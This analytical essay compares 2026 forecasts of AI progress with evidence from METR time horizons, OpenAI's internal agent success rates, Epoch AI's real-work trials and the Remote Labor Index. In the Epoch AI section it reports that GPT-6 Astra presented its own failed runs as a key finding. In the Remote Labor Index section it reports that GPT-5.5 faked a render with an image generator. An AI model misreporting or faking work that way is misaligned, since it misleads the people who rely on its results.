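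Even if the doubling time had returned to the old seven months, a 12-hour horizon in early February would have reached 24 hours by early September. Cotra's forecast was therefore almost certainly too low, although METR's old tasks could not measure by how much. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports a faster rate from Cotra's revision, which would take the horizon from 12 hours to about 100 hours at the end of the year. Half of all outcomes should exceed a forecaster's median, so one miss is weak evidence about Cotra's judgment. But the revision shows how much a single, imprecisely measured model can change a ten-month forecast.

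Other forecasters also underestimated 2026. Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose hopes for 2025 had proved too high, expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months before November, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. They interpret METR's assessment as implying a 1.7-fold speed-up, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

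| Forecast | Prediction | Later evidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 | A little over 1 hour in February 2026 | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | About 75% | Too fast |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Median horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | At least 16 hours by May | Almost certainly too slow |
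| Greenblatt, for 2026 | Speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 | 1.9 at Anthropic (1.5 to 2.8) | Probably too slow |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November | 1.7, inferred from METR's report | Probably too slow |

The last two results depend on METR's estimate for one company. If the true speed-up there was 1.3, Greenblatt was right and the AI Futures Project had no reason to change its model. The claim that Anthropic is ahead of *AI 2027* refers to the speed-up from AI, whereas the targets the scenario missed were for time horizons and test scores, so the claim does not mean that the original superexponential curve was accurate.

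The AI Futures Project nevertheless revised its forecasts substantially. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. By November every one of the forecasters expected it in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their simplest method, which extends the recent rate of progress without further acceleration, gives July or September 2027. Restricting their full model to simulated histories that match METR's estimate gives February 2027. All of these forecasts depend heavily on the same acceleration of about a year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

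In early 2026, some analysts had instead expected the fast growth since 2024 to return soon to the old rate. They reasoned that companies had been rapidly increasing the share of training compute used for reinforcement learning from a low level, and that once this share was large, reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total training compute. The argument resembles the one about training runs outgrowing the supply of chips. The limit is real, but its timing depends on how much compute companies already use for reinforcement learning, which they rarely disclose. METR's assessment and the longer time horizons show no such slowdown by the autumn of 2026, though analysts who expected it by 2027 could still be right.

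## How AI performs in real work against the trend lines

METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index describe success on tests, but most people who use them want to know what AI can do at work. AI may be less capable at work than on tests but improve just as fast, or it may also improve more slowly. If its time horizon at work is R times shorter than on tests and both double every D days, AI reaches any given horizon at work D·log₂R days after it does on tests. With R = 33 and D = 131, the delay is a constant 22 months. If the horizon at work doubles more slowly, the delay keeps growing, and the test trend becomes a poor basis for forecasting real work.

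### Research tasks inside OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI published data on how well coding agents do the work its researchers give them, and its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains the method. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Task length is an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people doing most of its tasks. The September figures count a task as a success even if a researcher stepped in to help, which happened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

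In November OpenAI published a follow-up with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeed without human help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. If 43% of the work moved from writing that code to monitoring, overall success would rise by 23 percentage points with no improvement in the models. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, although OpenAI had reported in September that agents were doing notably more monitoring. The change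 in overall success could also understate the models' improvement, if researchers gave better agents harder work of the same length.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the internal data to criticize the test-based forecasts. He compared horizons extrapolated from models' scores on Epoch AI's index with the same models' performance inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, which comes from the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

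Naam also compared the internal figures with the best model available on September 1, whose extrapolated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

OpenAI said in September that its agents could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It was describing work under human direction and did not promise 80% success, so the claim can be consistent with Naam's much shorter figure of twelve minutes. OpenAI's published success rates also support a figure close to Naam's. Fitting METR's formula to the two October rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

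The gap between the extrapolated horizon and OpenAI's internal one is smaller at 50% success than at 80%. If the internal 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a ratio of 33 implies an extrapolated 80% horizon of 6.6 hours. METR's 50% horizons are usually about five times as long as its 80% horizons, so the extrapolated 50% horizon would be about 33 hours, or 15 times the internal 50% horizon of 2.2 hours.

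### Are the horizons comparable?

The test horizons in Naam's comparison are estimates converted from index scores, not direct measurements. METR considers 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May, and the comparison uses a 50% horizon of 33 hours, about twice that limit. Its 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is nearly as long as the longest task in that set. A small error in converting scores into hours could therefore change the ratios a lot.

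METR and OpenAI may also count human time differently. METR's professionals are new to the project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, a job it lists at 12 minutes might take one of METR's professionals an hour, which would account for a fivefold difference.

In an addendum, Naam lists three other objections from critics: Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The last could matter most. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, perhaps because the data are missing or the idea was wrong, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's usual curve, this cuts the measured 80% horizon by a factor of five but the 50% horizon by only a third. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon.

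The objection about Anthropic is hard to assess because the company reports a measure that nobody can convert into a horizon for unaided work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude itself produced some of the ratings.

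These objections don't remove the basic problem that test tasks differ from most work. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* points out that the time horizons come from a narrow set of tasks and that how far they apply elsewhere is very unclear. Naam credits METR for working on this. METR's November update, published the day before his essay, found that the models were weak at tasks that require judgment, which supports part of his case. Newsroom America reports that the models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

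### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it.

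Some of the errors were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after being given many examples of Epoch AI's style.

A model that meets 65% of a task's requirements on average may still rarely produce acceptable work, because acceptable work has to meet all of them. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would meet all ten about 60% of the time, and at 99%, about 90% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how the average quality of models' work can rise steadily for years while almost none of it is usable, and then a great deal of it becomes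 usable.

Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index. This is good evidence that a model can get a record score on the index without being able to do the work of the people who compile it, but much weaker evidence that progress is slow. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If the researchers keep removing tasks that AI can do, AI will always fall short on the ones that remain.

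### Success and task length across occupations

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes a study of thousands of real-world tasks from across the economy. The researchers asked whether AI goes from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years ("crashing waves"), or improves more gradually (a "rising tide"). METR's results had suggested crashing waves. The MIT team found that AI was improving quickly but smoothly, and that crashing waves were the exception.

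The difference depends on β, the steepness in METR's formula. At METR's typical value of 0.86, success on tasks of a fixed length rises from 10% to 90% in 7.4 doublings of the horizon. OpenAI's October rates imply a β of 0.66, at which the same rise takes 9.6 doublings. If β were 0.2, it would take 32 doublings, or more than 11 years at 131 days per doubling.

When β is low, the horizon also exaggerates small improvements. Raising the success rate from 50% to 60% multiplies the horizon by 1.6 if β is 0.86, but by 7.6 if β is 0.2. The success rate is therefore safer to forecast than the horizon for work in which length has little to do with difficulty.

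### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success did not fall as projects got longer and may even have risen slightly. A time horizon has no meaning for such work, because models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

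Scores on the index started far below what the time horizons might suggest. Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, completed only 4.17% of the projects acceptably. But the best score has risen very fast, from 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025 to 15.8% about eight months later, with Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

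Some of the rise came from better tools and larger budgets. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models professional software they could operate by mouse and keyboard, and added a second agent to criticize the first one's work. It also set a budget of $150 per project for Fable 5, compared with $50 for other models, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

Two scores, 2.5% and 41.3%, are not enough to determine which curve to extend, since all four curves in the next table pass exactly through both.

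| Curve | About eight months after launch | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 14% | 151% | 550% |
| Straight line | 26% | 59% | 77% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 16% | 76% | 94% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 50% | 23% | 49% | 50% |

The exponential soon rises above 100% of the projects, which is impossible. The score of 15.8% is evidence against the straight line and the logistic with a ceiling of 50%, but a logistic with a ceiling of 70% would give 18% at that date, which is within the margin of error for 240 projects. The starting score of 2.5% is also imprecise because it represents only six projects. A different sample of similar work could easily have given 1% or 5%.

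The index also shows that AI judges can overrate newer models. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it to agree with people on earlier models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a render of a redesigned bathroom. The bathroom's 3D model was malformed, but a judge could discover this only by opening it. OpenAI's classifier might also overrate newer agents, which would exaggerate both their success and their improvement, though the results of research code are often easier to check.

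### A lower level or slower growth

These studies measure different things, but their growth rates can be compared by using the odds of success. In METR's formula, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task of fixed length by 2^0.86, or about 1.8. With a doubling every 131 days, the odds grow about fivefold a year.

| Series | Change in success rate | Growth in odds per year |
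|---|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2023 | | 5-fold |
| OpenAI, unaided, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% to 46% in seven months | 6-fold |
| OpenAI, unaided, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% to 35% in seven months | 9-fold |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months | 21-fold |

By this measure, AI has improved at least as fast in real work as on METR's tasks. Changes in delegation, tools and grading could explain some of the growth in the last three rows, so those rows do not establish that real work is catching up. But they are hard to reconcile with a general slowdown outside the test suites. A comparison without a formula leads to the same conclusion. OpenAI's agents succeeded more often at four- to eight-hour tasks in October than at tasks half as long in March, so their horizon at that success rate more than doubled in seven months.

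Naam nevertheless finds that the gap is widening, partly because his trend line is much steeper than METR's. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February, so reaching 26.7 hours by September 1 would require a doubling about every seven weeks. OpenAI's internal data do not show growth that fast. This mismatch is a good reason to distrust the extrapolated horizons, but it does not show that real work has fallen behind the trend METR measured.

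The other reason is the 80% success threshold. The same fit to OpenAI's March rates gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon had grown only 1.3-fold, doubling every 19 months. Agents may really be getting better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. Impossible tasks would have a similar effect, because they limit the success rate at every task length.

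However, the 80% figures are fragile because they are extrapolated from success rates of 46% or less. If agents had done worse on the longer tasks in October, succeeding at 32% instead of 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, with a doubling time of six months. Success rates on tasks of under an hour would give a much better estimate.

The data therefore show a large difference in level, but the growth rate at high reliability is uncertain, and long forecasts depend heavily on it. The 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents would grow from 12 minutes to a 40-hour week in 2.7 years if it doubled every 131 days, but in about 12 years if it doubled every 19 months.
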